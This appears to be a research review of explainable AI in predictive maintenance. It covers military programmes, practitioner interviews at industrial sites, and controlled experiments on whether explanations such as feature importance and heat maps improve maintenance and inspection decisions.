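Even a crew that understands and believes a warning may be unable to act on it. The Air Force chose components of its KC-135 refuelling aircraft for predictive maintenance because it had enough spares. Three years later, it had no replacements left for them. Early replacement can raise demand for parts in the short term. Military depots also refurbish many old parts instead of buying new ones, so a unit normally has to hand in a broken part to get a replacement. The Air Force and Navy had to arrange exceptions for their pilot projects so that units could replace parts that still worked.

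These shortages have continued. *Neglect With the Old, In With the New* (Schwartz, Dawoodani and Di Stasio, 2026) cites an estimate that the Air Force lacked funding for $8.9 billion worth of spare parts, and reports that some parts the Army needs take two years to arrive. A warning three months ahead would be far too late to order such a part. These figures concern military maintenance in general, but a predictive programme has to draw on the same stores.

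Staff are also short of time. The number of uniformed maintenance personnel fell by about 29,000 between 2007 and 2021. According to GAO, overburdened staff hesitate to work on something that has not broken yet. Staff at one site complained that documenting predictive maintenance separately took time away from more urgent work.

A unit that saves maintenance hours can risk losing staff. An army unit in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours of labour in a year by adjusting the timing of routine jobs such as oil changes. Military planners use maintenance hours to decide how many people a unit needs, so the savings could have led to staff cuts, and the Army had to exempt the unit.

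Poor records affect both the forecast and the repair. Army officials said that pilots often round up their flight hours to meet training requirements, which leads to more frequent maintenance than necessary. The rounding could also distort a model. If a part fails after 1,000 real hours but the log shows 1,100, a model trained on the log will learn that such parts last longer than they do. It will then overestimate the remaining life of any part whose hours come from an accurate sensor.

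Stock records can be wrong too. Schwartz and colleagues cite an audit of ten Navy ships whose spare-parts records were between 83% and 95% accurate, below the required 98%. A planner on such a ship may schedule a repair that needs a part the records list but the ship does not have.

Responsibility was also unclear. The Army had three offices in charge of coordinating predictive maintenance, but its officials said the offices lacked the authority and staff to do so. The Air Force office responsible for carrying out predictive maintenance could buy some of the equipment for it but could not increase the supply of spare parts, so explaining a warning to that office would not have made more parts available.

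This has partly changed. By January 2026, all four services had named a responsible body, and GAO had closed nine of its 16 recommendations. Six of the seven recommendations still open are for the Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force to set measures of success or monitor results.

These obstacles limit how much a better explanation can achieve. Suppose a fleet receives 100 correct warnings. Crews believe 60% of them, the part is in stock in 50% of cases, and staff are free in 80%. If these conditions are independent, crews act on 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 warnings. An explanation that raised belief to 90% would increase this to 36. Keeping every part in stock, without any explanation, would increase it to 48, and doing both would increase it to 72. These numbers are invented, but an organisation could measure its own by recording the reason whenever it does not act on a warning.

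### Programmes that paid off without explanations

The military services also told GAO about successes.

| Equipment | What monitoring led to | Result reported by the service |
|---|---|---|
| Apache helicopter | Sensors detected a fault in the nose gearbox, which might have failed within hours | Possibly an accident avoided and two lives saved |
| H-1 helicopters | Crews replaced cracked or contaminated bearings | An estimated 29 emergency landings avoided |
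| F/A-18 jets | Software flagged components that were wearing out | About 80% fewer episodes of pilots impaired by low oxygen, pressure loss or similar causes |
| B-1 bomber | A contractor's data analysis located a shorted wire | Perhaps hundreds of hours of work saved |
| Amphibious assault vehicles | An 18-month trial | Downtime down 32%, maintenance hours down 69% |

GAO does not mention any explanation of how a model reached its output in these cases. In several of them, maintainers could probably tell from the warning where to look. The DoD Inspector General describes similar software for the Black Hawk helicopter that checks whether a part is trending towards its maintenance threshold, so that maintainers can replace it. When a measurement is tied to a single component, maintainers don't need a separate method to locate the fault.

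The B-1 case was different because maintainers already knew that something was wrong but could not find the wire. The analysis was useful because it located the fault, which is the first of the four needs that Pashami and colleagues list.

The size of these benefits is uncertain. Episodes among the jets' pilots had risen from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017 before the Navy introduced the software in 2019. There was no comparison group, so other safety measures could have caused part of the later fall.

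The Army says predictive maintenance on its Chinook helicopters avoided $24 million in costs and freed 6,237 hours of work. For Black Hawks, it reports $215 million and 5,324 hours. That is about $3,800 for each hour freed on the Chinooks and $40,000 on the Black Hawks. Differences in parts prices and fleet size might explain the gap, but GAO does not show the calculations. Army officials acknowledged that they lacked the data to show that predictive maintenance had improved aircraft readiness.

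Private companies also report gains. Industry sources told GAO that predictive maintenance had cut roadside breakdowns of trucks by 20%, and one airline claimed that more than 95% of its warnings were valid. These are the companies' own claims, and the airline's figure does not cover failures that came without a warning. If the figure is accurate, mechanics there would find a real problem behind at least 19 of every 20 warnings, which is a good reason to act on the next one even if they cannot follow how the model produced it.

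## Interviews and workshops: what practitioners ask for

The crews and technicians in the field studies had to work with the warnings they received. Other researchers have asked people in industry what they would like to see beside a warning, or shown them a prototype and recorded their opinions. The answers seem to conflict. At a chip maker, none of the engineers asked for feature-importance scores, while operators at a power plant rated a feature-importance chart highest of all the explanations on their screen.

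### Four engineers at a chip maker

Some chip factories use software that predicts a product's properties, such as the thickness of a thin film, from the machine's sensor readings. This reduces the need for physical measurements. In *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić asked four engineers at the manufacturer Infineon what they would need before trusting such software. Two were process engineers, who keep the equipment running reliably day to day, and two were development engineers, who work on new recipes for the machines. They had been with the company for 1.5 to 25 years, and each interview lasted about 15 minutes.

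None of the four asked for attribution scores, although SHAP is well established in this kind of software. The process engineers wanted to know what is currently wrong and where to look. They also wanted to see which inputs the system uses and whether these are within their limits. They asked that the system recognise maintenance work, a changed recipe or a new product. This is sensible, because a new part can behave differently from the old one and shift the readings after a repair.

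The development engineers instead wanted a basic understanding of the algorithm, a confidence score, and a sign of whether the system had enough data for the case at hand. They also asked what-if questions, such as whether the system could predict the outcome of switching several settings.

Much of what the engineers said about trust concerned evidence rather than explanations. One would first run the system in parallel with the existing procedures and compare the results. Another would trust it after several years of correct predictions. A similar track record could also have helped the US maintainers who wanted reasons for replacing a working part.

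The engineers also agreed that people must be responsible for the system's mistakes, and they wanted management to decide who, which no chart can do. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), which examines two predictive maintenance cases through interviews and group discussions, similarly warns that a focus on what AI can do tends to draw attention away from organisational questions.

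None of the four engineers brought up attribution, but this is only weak evidence that they don't want it. They hardly used AI in their daily work, the prepared questions did not mention attribution, and Mević and Krivić do not report showing anyone an attribution chart. People who have never seen a SHAP plot are unlikely to ask for one. The sample is also small. Even if a third of all such engineers would ask for attribution scores, there would be a 20% chance that none of four did.

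Mević and Krivić argue that SHAP scores neither locate faults nor suggest where to intervene. This is their own assessment, which they present alongside the engineers' requests, not a conclusion the engineers reached after trying SHAP.

The contrast between the two roles is also uncertain, since two people per role could differ for personal reasons. According to the paper's discussion, the process engineers did not want abstract knowledge of the model, but according to its findings, participants in general wanted to understand how the system "thinks".

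### Five operators at a power plant

Four or five operators run a 900-megawatt unit of the coal-fired power plant at Boxberg in Germany. Their shifts include long quiet periods, but the work becomes much busier and more complicated when something goes wrong. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes a dashboard that could help at such moments. Researchers at the engineering company ABB developed it with LEAG, the plant's owner.

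An autoencoder supplies the anomaly scores, and the operator works through them in steps:

1. The operator picks an area of the plant, such as the system that grinds the coal, and sees its anomaly scores over time.
2. After the operator selects one anomaly, the dashboard highlights similar ones from the past. It finds them by comparing how the reconstruction error is spread across the signals, which works as a kind of fingerprint.
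3. A ring-shaped chart shows how much each signal contributed to the anomaly.
4. Clicking on a signal brings up two curves, one for the actual readings and one for the autoencoder's copy, which stands in for the normal course.
5. A list shows the control system's alarms from the same period.

In September 2023 the researchers presented the dashboard to operators at the company's training centre and then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. Their experience ranged from a few months to about 40 years. Some worked in the control room, and others were field operators, who go out into the plant to inspect and correct problems. The interviewees rated each element of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

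| Element | What the operators thought of it |
|---|---|
| Signal contributions | Highest rating from all five, because it helps them decide where to send the field operator |
| Actual and expected curves | Mostly top ratings; making this comparison today takes many manual steps |
| Related alarms | High ratings, because operators otherwise have to search for these alarms themselves |
| Similar past anomalies | Useful above all when someone has already found the cause of the earlier case |
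| Buttons to confirm or reject an anomaly | Worries that a colleague who always clicks "reject" could hide real faults |

The ratings for the alarm list surprised the researchers, who had doubted its value because the control system already shows every alarm. The operators explained that seeing only the alarms that belong to the anomaly saves time. For past cases, they pointed to the logbook where field operators record repairs. An entry could suggest a fix for the new problem, which analyzing the sensor data alone cannot do.

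One operator wanted a line on the chart to mark the score at which an anomaly becomes critical. Another suggestion was to translate the sensor codes into plain words, since a young field operator cannot be expected to know them all. All five agreed that the software should only alert them and never intervene by itself.

These favourable opinions are about a demonstration of the dashboard on exported data. Dix and colleagues did not test whether operators found faults faster or more often with it. The people who asked for the ratings had also helped to build the dashboard, which may have led the operators to rate it more generously. With five participants, a one-point change in one person's rating moves the average by 0.2, so small differences between the elements mean little.

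### Why the answers differ

The process engineers at Infineon asked where to look, and the operators at Boxberg liked the ring chart because they thought it would show them where to look. It is unclear whether a ranking of signals can meet that need, and the Boxberg chart had several advantages over a SHAP plot shown alone.

To begin with, it was a simpler kind of score. The dashboard adds up each signal's reconstruction errors over the period of the anomaly. Signal i then gets the share

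Eᵢ / (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)

where Eᵢ is the sum for that signal and n is the number of signals. A large share means that the readings were far from the autoencoder's copy. The operator can check this directly by looking at the two curves, while a Shapley value has no such counterpart in the plant's data.

The curves also show information that the shares leave out. Suppose the copy differs from one signal by 12 units for five minutes and from another by 1 unit for an hour, with one reading a minute. Each signal's errors add up to 60, so the two signals get equal shares. The curves would show a short, large disturbance in the first and a long, steady deviation in the second, and an operator might respond to these differently.

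The operator had also done much of the search before the ring chart appeared, by choosing an area of the plant, so the chart only had to rank the signals within that area. The sensor codes follow a standard that identifies the equipment, and experienced operators can read them. Control-room and field operators look at the screens together and discuss an anomaly before anyone goes out. The operators could therefore identify the component from the signal themselves, using knowledge that was not in the model.

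The chart can be inaccurate despite high ratings. If the autoencoder spreads error from a faulty sensor to healthy ones, the "expected" curve is wrong too. In the earlier example with readings of 3, 0 and 0, the dashboard would draw an expected value of 1 for the two healthy sensors, so their normal readings would look too low. A short demonstration is unlikely to reveal this problem.

The ratings are still evidence against the strongest version of the claim by Pashami and colleagues, that feature importance serves none of the needs they list, because operators with decades of experience expected it to help them locate a fault. The ratings are much more consistent with the weaker claim that feature importance is rarely helpful in practice, since here it came with trends, alarms and past cases.

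The Boxberg study was part of EXPLAIN, a research project that ran from 2022 to 2025 with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. The project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, also reports that operators found feature importance the most helpful, but it cites the same interviews, so it is not independent evidence.

### Forecasts in a copper mine and a pulp mill

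Operators reacted less favourably when the project's researchers used importance scores to explain a forecast instead of an anomaly. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a dashboard with eight control-room operators from copper mining and six from a pulp mill. For the mine, the model forecast the result of flotation, which separates copper minerals from ground rock. For the mill, it forecast Kappa, a measure of how much lignin remains in the pulp. The dashboard showed the forecast, its past accuracy, a matrix of sensor importance and the sensor readings.

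Most operators did not understand the matrix at first glance, but it was still useful because they looked first at the sensors with high scores. The Boxberg operators hoped to use the ring chart in a similar way.

Operators had trouble interpreting the scores. Those who knew less about AI often thought that a change in an important sensor would cause the forecast value to change, so they were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. This is normal in forecasting, because the latest value of a slowly changing quantity often predicts the next one well. The copper model also used the day of the month, which the operators never consider in their work. Some participants understood the matrix but disagreed with its priorities.

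Feature importance probably means less to an operator when it explains a forecast than when it explains an anomaly. The sensor with the largest reconstruction error is at least behaving unusually, whatever the reason, but a forecast may depend most on a sensor that is reading normally.

More worryingly, most participants wrongly thought the model would adjust the important variables itself. A few believed it could change the chemical dosage in the copper process. They were used to automatic controls that do such things. Zhang and colleagues point out that this belief could make operators passive. In maintenance, someone could fail to act on a warning because they believe the software is already dealing with it.

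The operators also made little use of information about accuracy. The dashboard showed how often past values had fallen within certain intervals, and some operators mistook these intervals for the limits the process should stay within. Even after the researchers explained the display, participants generally did not use it to judge the forecast. Infineon's development engineers asked for confidence scores, but providing a score evidently does not ensure that people will use it.

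The operators spent time comparing sensors. They normally plot several variables together and look for patterns they know from experience. The prototype could not fit all the sensors on one screen, so they had to find a value, remember it and scroll to the next. A better layout might have helped them as much as a better explanation method.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone was not enough for these users. Their test supports this, but they ran it on a separate system in a separate room for safety. Participants also compared all the explanations at once, so the test could not cleanly separate the effect of the matrix from that of the other displays.

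### Asking "what if?"

Operators at a pulp mill preferred a forecast they could experiment with. Their adjustments can take hours to affect the pulp, so they have to act well ahead. In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) studied how such operators could give feedback to a forecasting model. They interviewed five operators in the control room, held design workshops with six, and had three others try the resulting prototype.

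The workshop participants saw little point in rating the model's predictions, and one expected to tire of it because it brought no direct benefit. The group preferred an interactive graph in which the operator can add a planned adjustment, or a disturbance such as moist wood chips, and see how the forecast changes. An operator who tried the prototype said that "today we guess a lot" and that the graph would let them test things first. The operators also considered it essential to have an overview of the sensors the model uses.

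The three evaluators worked with a clickable mock-up, so they judged the idea and not the quality of the model's forecasts. A model trained on past records may give poor forecasts for what-if questions. In the earlier example of the worn pumps, the model would forecast a longer life at a higher load, when a higher load actually shortens it. An interactive graph would make this wrong advice easier to come across and probably more convincing.

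Planners' what-if questions, such as "Can we run this pump at half load until Friday?", are even harder to answer. This one requires a model of how load affects the damage, and the records may contain few cases of a pump running at half load.

### Planning repairs for mining machines

The people in these studies mostly watch or adjust a process. Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin (2024), in *Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS Prototype*, worked with nine people from five Canadian mines who deal with maintenance itself. A CMMS (computerized maintenance management system) is software that stores a company's work orders and maintenance schedule. Five participants were supervisors, one was a planner, one an assistant specialist, and two managed maintenance data.

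Each participant planned a week's maintenance by video call for an imaginary fleet of 17 underground machines. They had to choose three loaders, pick four or five jobs for each and enter the jobs in a calendar. They did this once with ordinary preventive maintenance and once with predictions. In the second case, the software showed how many engine-hours each machine had left, with a confidence score. It also suggested machines and jobs, and could fill in the calendar. The researchers had written the predictions in advance and made them reliable.

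Afterwards, the participants ranked four ways to present a prediction:

1. The remaining life in engine-hours.
2. The same number with a measure of confidence.
3. Both of these in plain English, with a suggested action.
4. All of this with a graph of the probabilities and a timeline for the maintenance.

Six of the nine participants ranked the graph first, although the researchers had expected the plain-English text to win. The bare number came last overall. Supervisors tended to like the graph most, while participants in other roles preferred the text. Two people found the graph hard to understand, and two others thought an expert did not need a suggested action.

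The preference for the graph makes sense for people who schedule repairs. In the earlier example of a 30-day forecast, the best date depended on how uncertain the forecast was. Unlike a single number, a graph of the probabilities shows this uncertainty.

Robatto Simard and colleagues conclude that participants were willing to rely on predictions that came with suitable explanations. Participants averaged 4.83 out of 7 on a questionnaire about reliance, which the researchers interpret as general trust. But the researchers did not vary the explanation while participants were planning, so the test cannot show that reliance depended on it.

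The participants' behaviour suggests that their willingness to follow the software did not depend much on explanations. During the planning task, the software showed only the number and its confidence score, and seven of the nine participants followed its suggestions without questioning them. Seven later ranked this presentation third out of four because it gave too little information for a sound decision, so at least five people did both. They may have taken an imaginary fleet less seriously than their own, or assumed that the researchers' software was right.

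The software was right in this test, so following it did no harm. Following the Scania model in the same way would be expensive, because nearly all its urgent warnings were false. The participants seemed uneasy about relying on the software. Many who trusted it also said they wanted a good way to monitor its decisions. One person wanted to test the system thoroughly before trusting it, and another found its suggestions too unclear to rely on.

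Three participants wanted information they lacked about staff, costs and the availability of parts. The researchers had left out staffing and parts so that everyone could finish the task, but they acknowledge that this removed a substantial part of the planning.

None of the four presentations showed which sensors had influenced the prediction or what was wrong with the machine, though the list of jobs showed what to repair. The study is therefore useful evidence on deadlines and confidence, but it did not test feature importance.

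### Needs by role

In *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) propose that explanations should differ by role. They compare roles by the time people have and the expertise they bring. Plant operators often have to respond quickly, and how much they know depends heavily on their experience in that plant. Process engineers usually have more time and a stronger theoretical background. In predictive maintenance, maintenance engineers look far ahead and can judge whether the model's output is plausible, while operators and schedulers need to know about failures expected sooner. The researchers base this on their experience of industrial projects and present it as theses that still need testing.

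Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer, in *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, reach similar conclusions from about a year of design meetings with industrial partners. They recommend very short explanations for machine operators, more precise ones for experts in the field, and as many as desired for AI experts. They propose producing these by training decision trees of different depths to imitate the black box, but had not yet tested whether this helps users. Deeper trees imitate the model more closely but are harder to read.

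Mendoza and colleagues also describe a case at Volvo similar to choosing a repair. The company had three repair lines for broken parts, each more specialised than the one before. Workers on the less specialised lines kept misjudging how complicated a job was and passing it on, which created a bottleneck. A black-box model could predict the right line, but workers distrusted it. Researchers then added explanations, which Mendoza and colleagues say relieved some of the distrust, but they give no figures.

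The table lists what people asked for or valued in the interviews and tests. The last column counts research groups instead of papers, because the studies at the power plant, the copper mine and the pulp mill all involved ABB researchers in the same project. The other two groups conducted the Infineon interviews and the Canadian mining test.

| Need | Who asked for it or valued it | Support |
|---|---|---|
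| Location: what is wrong and where to look | Process engineers at the chip maker; control-room and field operators at the power plant | Two groups |
| Severity and deadline | Maintenance supervisors and planners at the mines; one power-plant operator, who wanted a line for critical scores | Two groups, but one of them through a single person |
| Confidence in the prediction | Development engineers at the chip maker; maintenance staff at the mines | Two groups, though copper and pulp operators made little use of it |
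| Context, such as recent maintenance | Process engineers, for repairs and recipe changes; power-plant operators, for related alarms; mine staff, for labour, costs and parts | All three groups |
| Past cases and their fixes | Control-room and field operators at the power plant | One group |
| Options and their consequences | Development engineers and pulp-mill operators, for process settings; most mine staff, for suggested actions | All three groups |

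Only context and options have support from all three groups, and people meant different things by them. A development engineer who asks what happens if a setting changes needs a model of the product, while a supervisor choosing between two loaders needs to know about the workshop. A single display labelled "context" probably wouldn't satisfy both.

The low count for past cases may undervalue them. In the British railway control rooms, technicians checked earlier faults at the same location when they diagnosed a new one. These observations are stronger evidence than another set of ratings would be, because they came from real work instead of a demonstration. However, past cases need to be presented carefully. In a prototype for the copper process, the EXPLAIN Project found that drawing past trends over current ones could confuse operators.

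Practitioners' requests and behaviour differ most over confidence information. Infineon's engineers asked for it and the mine staff preferred it to a bare number, but most copper and pulp operators did not use it when they had it. How it was presented may explain part of this difference. The mine staff saw when a machine was likely to need maintenance, which they could turn into a date, whereas the copper and pulp operators saw how often past results had fallen within certain intervals, which gave them no obvious next step.

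### The people missing from the interviews

These studies offer limited evidence about repairs because of the participants' jobs. The engineers at Infineon deal with product quality, and the operators in copper and pulp adjust a continuous process, where they may be able to correct a poor adjustment a few hours later. A technician who acts on a poor explanation may take apart a healthy machine and leave the damaged one to fail.

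The field operators at Boxberg come closest to that technician, since they inspect and correct faults, but Dix and colleagues do not report their ratings separately. The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook also describes a vibration analyst, who looks for damage in equipment and wants to plan maintenance better. However, its user results for anomaly detection come from the power plant.

According to the guidebook, one reason for such gaps is that experienced industrial staff are hard to recruit for research and often too busy to take part. The mechanics who carry out the repairs are almost entirely absent from these studies. Unlike the workshop staff in the story of the train, none of the participants had to decide which part to replace.

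## Controlled experiments: do explanations improve maintenance judgments?

Researchers can test whether an explanation leads to better decisions by giving people the same warnings with and without it and comparing what they decide. People's opinions of the explanation do not show this. Few researchers have run such experiments for maintenance. An experiment at the University of Toronto found no clear benefit. One at a Siemens factory found a large benefit, but its participants were inspecting products, not repairing machines.

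### Hydraulic components in Toronto

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, asked 24 chemical-engineering students to judge the condition of a valve, a pump or a cooler in a hydraulic system. Before the student answered each case, a decision aid estimated the condition as normal, minor malfunction or failure. Ten of the students had worked in the process industry, for about two years on average.

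Each student worked through 48 cases, 12 with each of four screens. The basic screen showed the aid's estimate, a diagram of the system, the sensor readings and a table of probabilities. A second screen added feature weights, a form of feature importance, for five readings. A third instead added decision rules, which gave the thresholds for the most heavily weighted readings, and the fourth added both the weights and the rules.

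The aid was wrong in eight cases, two with each screen. In four, it used a reading that the fictional company's guidelines did not allow for that component. In the other four, it gave too much weight to a calculated reading so close to its threshold that noise could have pushed it over.

The table compares each richer screen with the basic one. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio above 1 means the odds were higher with the explanation. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

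| Added to the basic screen | Odds ratio for a correct judgment | Odds ratio for rejecting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | 1.52 (p = 0.06) | 1.43 (p = 0.42) |
| Decision rules | 0.96 (p = 0.88) | 1.30 (p = 0.55) |
| Both | 1.23 (p = 0.33) | 1.43 (p = 0.42) |

Feature weights came closest to a detectable benefit. If students were right 70% of the time with the basic screen, an odds ratio of 1.52 would raise this to 78%. Feature weights also came close for following correct advice, with an odds ratio of 1.61 (p = 0.07). No screen significantly changed the students' trust, workload, speed or confidence. (For confidence, the paper gives p = 0.66, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.06, so this may be a misprint.)

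### How much the Toronto result rules out

The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 2.34 for the factor by which feature weights change the odds of a correct judgment. The true effect could be anywhere from practically nothing to more than doubling the odds, so this result does not prove that explanations have no effect.

The experiment's evidence was weakest on how students handled wrong estimates, because it included only 48 judgments of them for each screen. If an explanation had raised students' rejection rate for wrong estimates from 50% to 70%, the experiment would have had only about an even chance of detecting the increase.

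The students also had little need for an explanation. The researchers had trained them to look up five readings, find the probability of each condition for each reading, and average the probabilities. Suppose one reading indicates a 90% chance that a pump has failed and a 10% chance that it has a minor malfunction, while the other four each indicate 30% and 70%. The averages are 42% and 58%, so the right answer is a minor malfunction. An aid that gave the first reading a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each would estimate a 66% chance of failure. A student who followed the procedure would reject this estimate without seeing the weights. Technicians rarely have such a procedure for checking a black-box warning.

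The researchers set the weights themselves, using engineering principles, rather than computing them with SHAP or a similar method. The original model used 68 features and thousands of decision trees, which was too much for a controlled experiment, so they kept five features per component. They acknowledge that students might have benefited more without these restrictions. But a chart generated from the actual model could also be harder to use, especially if it spreads the error from a faulty sensor to healthy ones.

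The screen always named the component in question. Students judged how bad its condition was, but they never had to find the faulty part or choose a repair.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten experiments on showing people how automation works and could not conclude that doing so improves performance on average. The benefit may be absent, or it may be too small and variable to detect.

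### A simulated vehicle with a fault

A doctoral experiment at Mississippi State University (May 2026) comes closer to testing fault isolation. Participants drove a simulated vehicle that began to break down because of a predetermined fault. They were helped by a predictive maintenance model with no explanation, a graphical explanation, a textual explanation or both. They then had to identify the fault, which stood in for repairing it.

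The experiment measured how accurately participants identified the fault, how quickly they completed the drive while keeping the vehicle in good condition, and how confident and satisfied they were. The public abstract gives no results. The design can test whether an explanation helps someone find a fault, but not whether that person would then choose a sensible repair, because identifying the fault was enough to fix the vehicle.

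### Heat maps at a Siemens factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested explanations on factory workers in a task that copied their real job. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers judged 200 photographs of circuit boards, of which 28 had a defect such as a missing component. Every worker saw a reference photograph of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map highlighting where the board seemed to deviate from a faultless one.

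The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. The table gives the average results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good cases that people passed and the share of bad cases that they caught.

| Result | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
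| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers took about five seconds per board with or without the heat map. With it, 73% of them did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. The researchers excluded eight other workers, six for running out of time and two for approving every board, but report that the conclusions held when these workers were included.

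The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five boards, missing two of the 28 defects and wrongly flagging three of the 172 good boards. The improvement from 86.4% to 96.9% therefore amounts to about half a board per worker. It was statistically significant, but it is based on only those five errors, and others might be harder to spot.

The radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions when they had heat maps. The AI seems to have been wrong on only five X-rays, so the difference could be due to chance. Senoner and colleagues conclude that explanations make experts more likely to overrule a wrong AI, but only the factory experiment supports that. Most of the radiologists' gain came from following correct predictions more often.

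### Why a marked region may help more than a ranked list

If a component is missing from a circuit board, a good heat map marks where it should be, and the factory worker can check that area against the reference photograph within seconds. A sensor chart shows only where an effect was measured, and the faulty part may be elsewhere. A technician who sees that oil temperature contributed most to an alarm may have to stop the compressor and open it to learn more.

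Checking a board apparently required little expertise. When the researchers repeated the factory task with non-experts recruited online, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. The benefit therefore probably came more from knowing where to look than from comparing the AI's reasoning with specialist knowledge.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* notes that earlier research on visual cues suggests marking a region might also have drawbacks. For example, a worker who looks only at the marked area could miss a defect elsewhere on the board.

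For a machine, the nearest equivalent might be a mark on its technical drawing, next to the actual and expected readings. But someone would first have to establish which component the unusual readings point to, and operators could find a wrong mark more convincing than a vague chart.

The two experiments cannot show how much the explanation's format matters, because they also differed in other ways. The Toronto aid was wrong in 17% of cases and the Siemens AI in 2.5%, and the students had a procedure for working out the answer themselves.

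### When people accept wrong advice

The largest recent summary of explanation experiments, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), compared AI predictions with and without explanations, using studies with 7,706 participants in total. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The summary does not directly measure over-reliance, the researchers' term for accepting wrong advice.

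The true benefit may be smaller still. In studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The gain was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The studies covered many kinds of classification task, so the average may not apply to machine faults.

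Average accuracy can rise even while over-reliance gets worse. Suppose a model gives technicians 1,000 recommendations for a compressor, 900 of them correct, and an explanation makes technicians more willing to follow all of them, right or wrong. A technician who rejects a recommendation spends 500 on an inspection that finds the real fault, while following a wrong one leads to a breakdown that costs 20,000.

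| Result | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed, out of 900 | 810 | 855 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Right decisions, out of 1,000 | 860 | 885 |
| Cost of inspections and breakdowns | 1,070,000 | 1,437,500 |

The technicians make the right decision more often, but costs rise by about a third because their remaining mistakes are more expensive.

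In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of appropriate responses to AI advice by 2 to 4 percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which collected 6,400 judgments, explanations affected how often people followed the AI but had no detectable effect on how often their judgments were right.

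Explanations can also lead people to check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people who saw more of the automation's reasoning verified it less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. The paper presents the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time. In a workshop, whether less checking is a benefit would depend on how often the model is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

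One possible reason is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence and don't evaluate its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites research that found this. When the AI was wrong, participants in that research performed best with the displays they liked and trusted least. The high ratings from the Boxberg power-plant operators therefore may not mean that explanations improved their decisions.

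An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the advice is correct. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study of 160 people, those who saw incorrect explanations with correct advice picked up flawed reasoning that impaired their later performance. A correct alarm whose explanation ranks the wrong sensor first could similarly teach a technician a false connection that affects later repairs.

Feedback may reduce this risk. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. Explanations were associated with gains when participants learned whether their decisions had been right, and with losses when they did not. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. Technicians often lack such feedback, for instance when nobody tells them whether a part they removed was damaged.

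### Measuring the quality of an explanation

An explanation can be good in one respect and poor in another, so researchers need several measures. The first three in the table are based on definitions in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025). The last two are specific to maintenance.

| Measure | A test for a compressor warning |
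|---|---|
| Completeness: how accurately it describes the model | Change a top-ranked reading and see whether the output responds |
| Stability: whether it stays similar under similar conditions | Repeat the explanation with slightly different readings |
| Interpretability: how easily people can understand it | Ask technicians what the chart does and does not mean |
| Accuracy about the machine | Compare the part it points to with a fault that researchers have planted |
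| Effect on the decision | Compare the repairs people choose with and without it |

Paterakis and colleagues write that a ranked list of variables leaves decision-makers with questions such as why one variable appears more influential than another, how a feasible intervention would change the prediction, and whether the data are reliable in all operating conditions. A test of interpretability could include these questions, since technicians may understand what a bar means and still be unable to answer them.

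The EXPLAIN project's guidebook, published through the European research programme ITEA, recommends evaluating the model's performance and the explanation's accuracy separately. Operators often do not distinguish the two, so they may blame a good model for a poor explanation or trust a poor model because its explanation is good.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments asked working technicians to choose a repair for a real machine. Researchers could test such choices by planting known faults in compressors at a training centre, such as a stuck valve, a worn seal, a leaking pipe or a broken sensor. Working compressor technicians would each handle ten warnings, two of them false alarms. For each warning, they could inspect the machine, replace a part or leave the machine running.

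The researchers would randomly assign each technician to one of three displays:

1. The warning and the sensor readings that technicians normally have.
2. The same information with a feature-importance chart, calculated from the real model.
3. The same information with the suspected area marked on a technical drawing.

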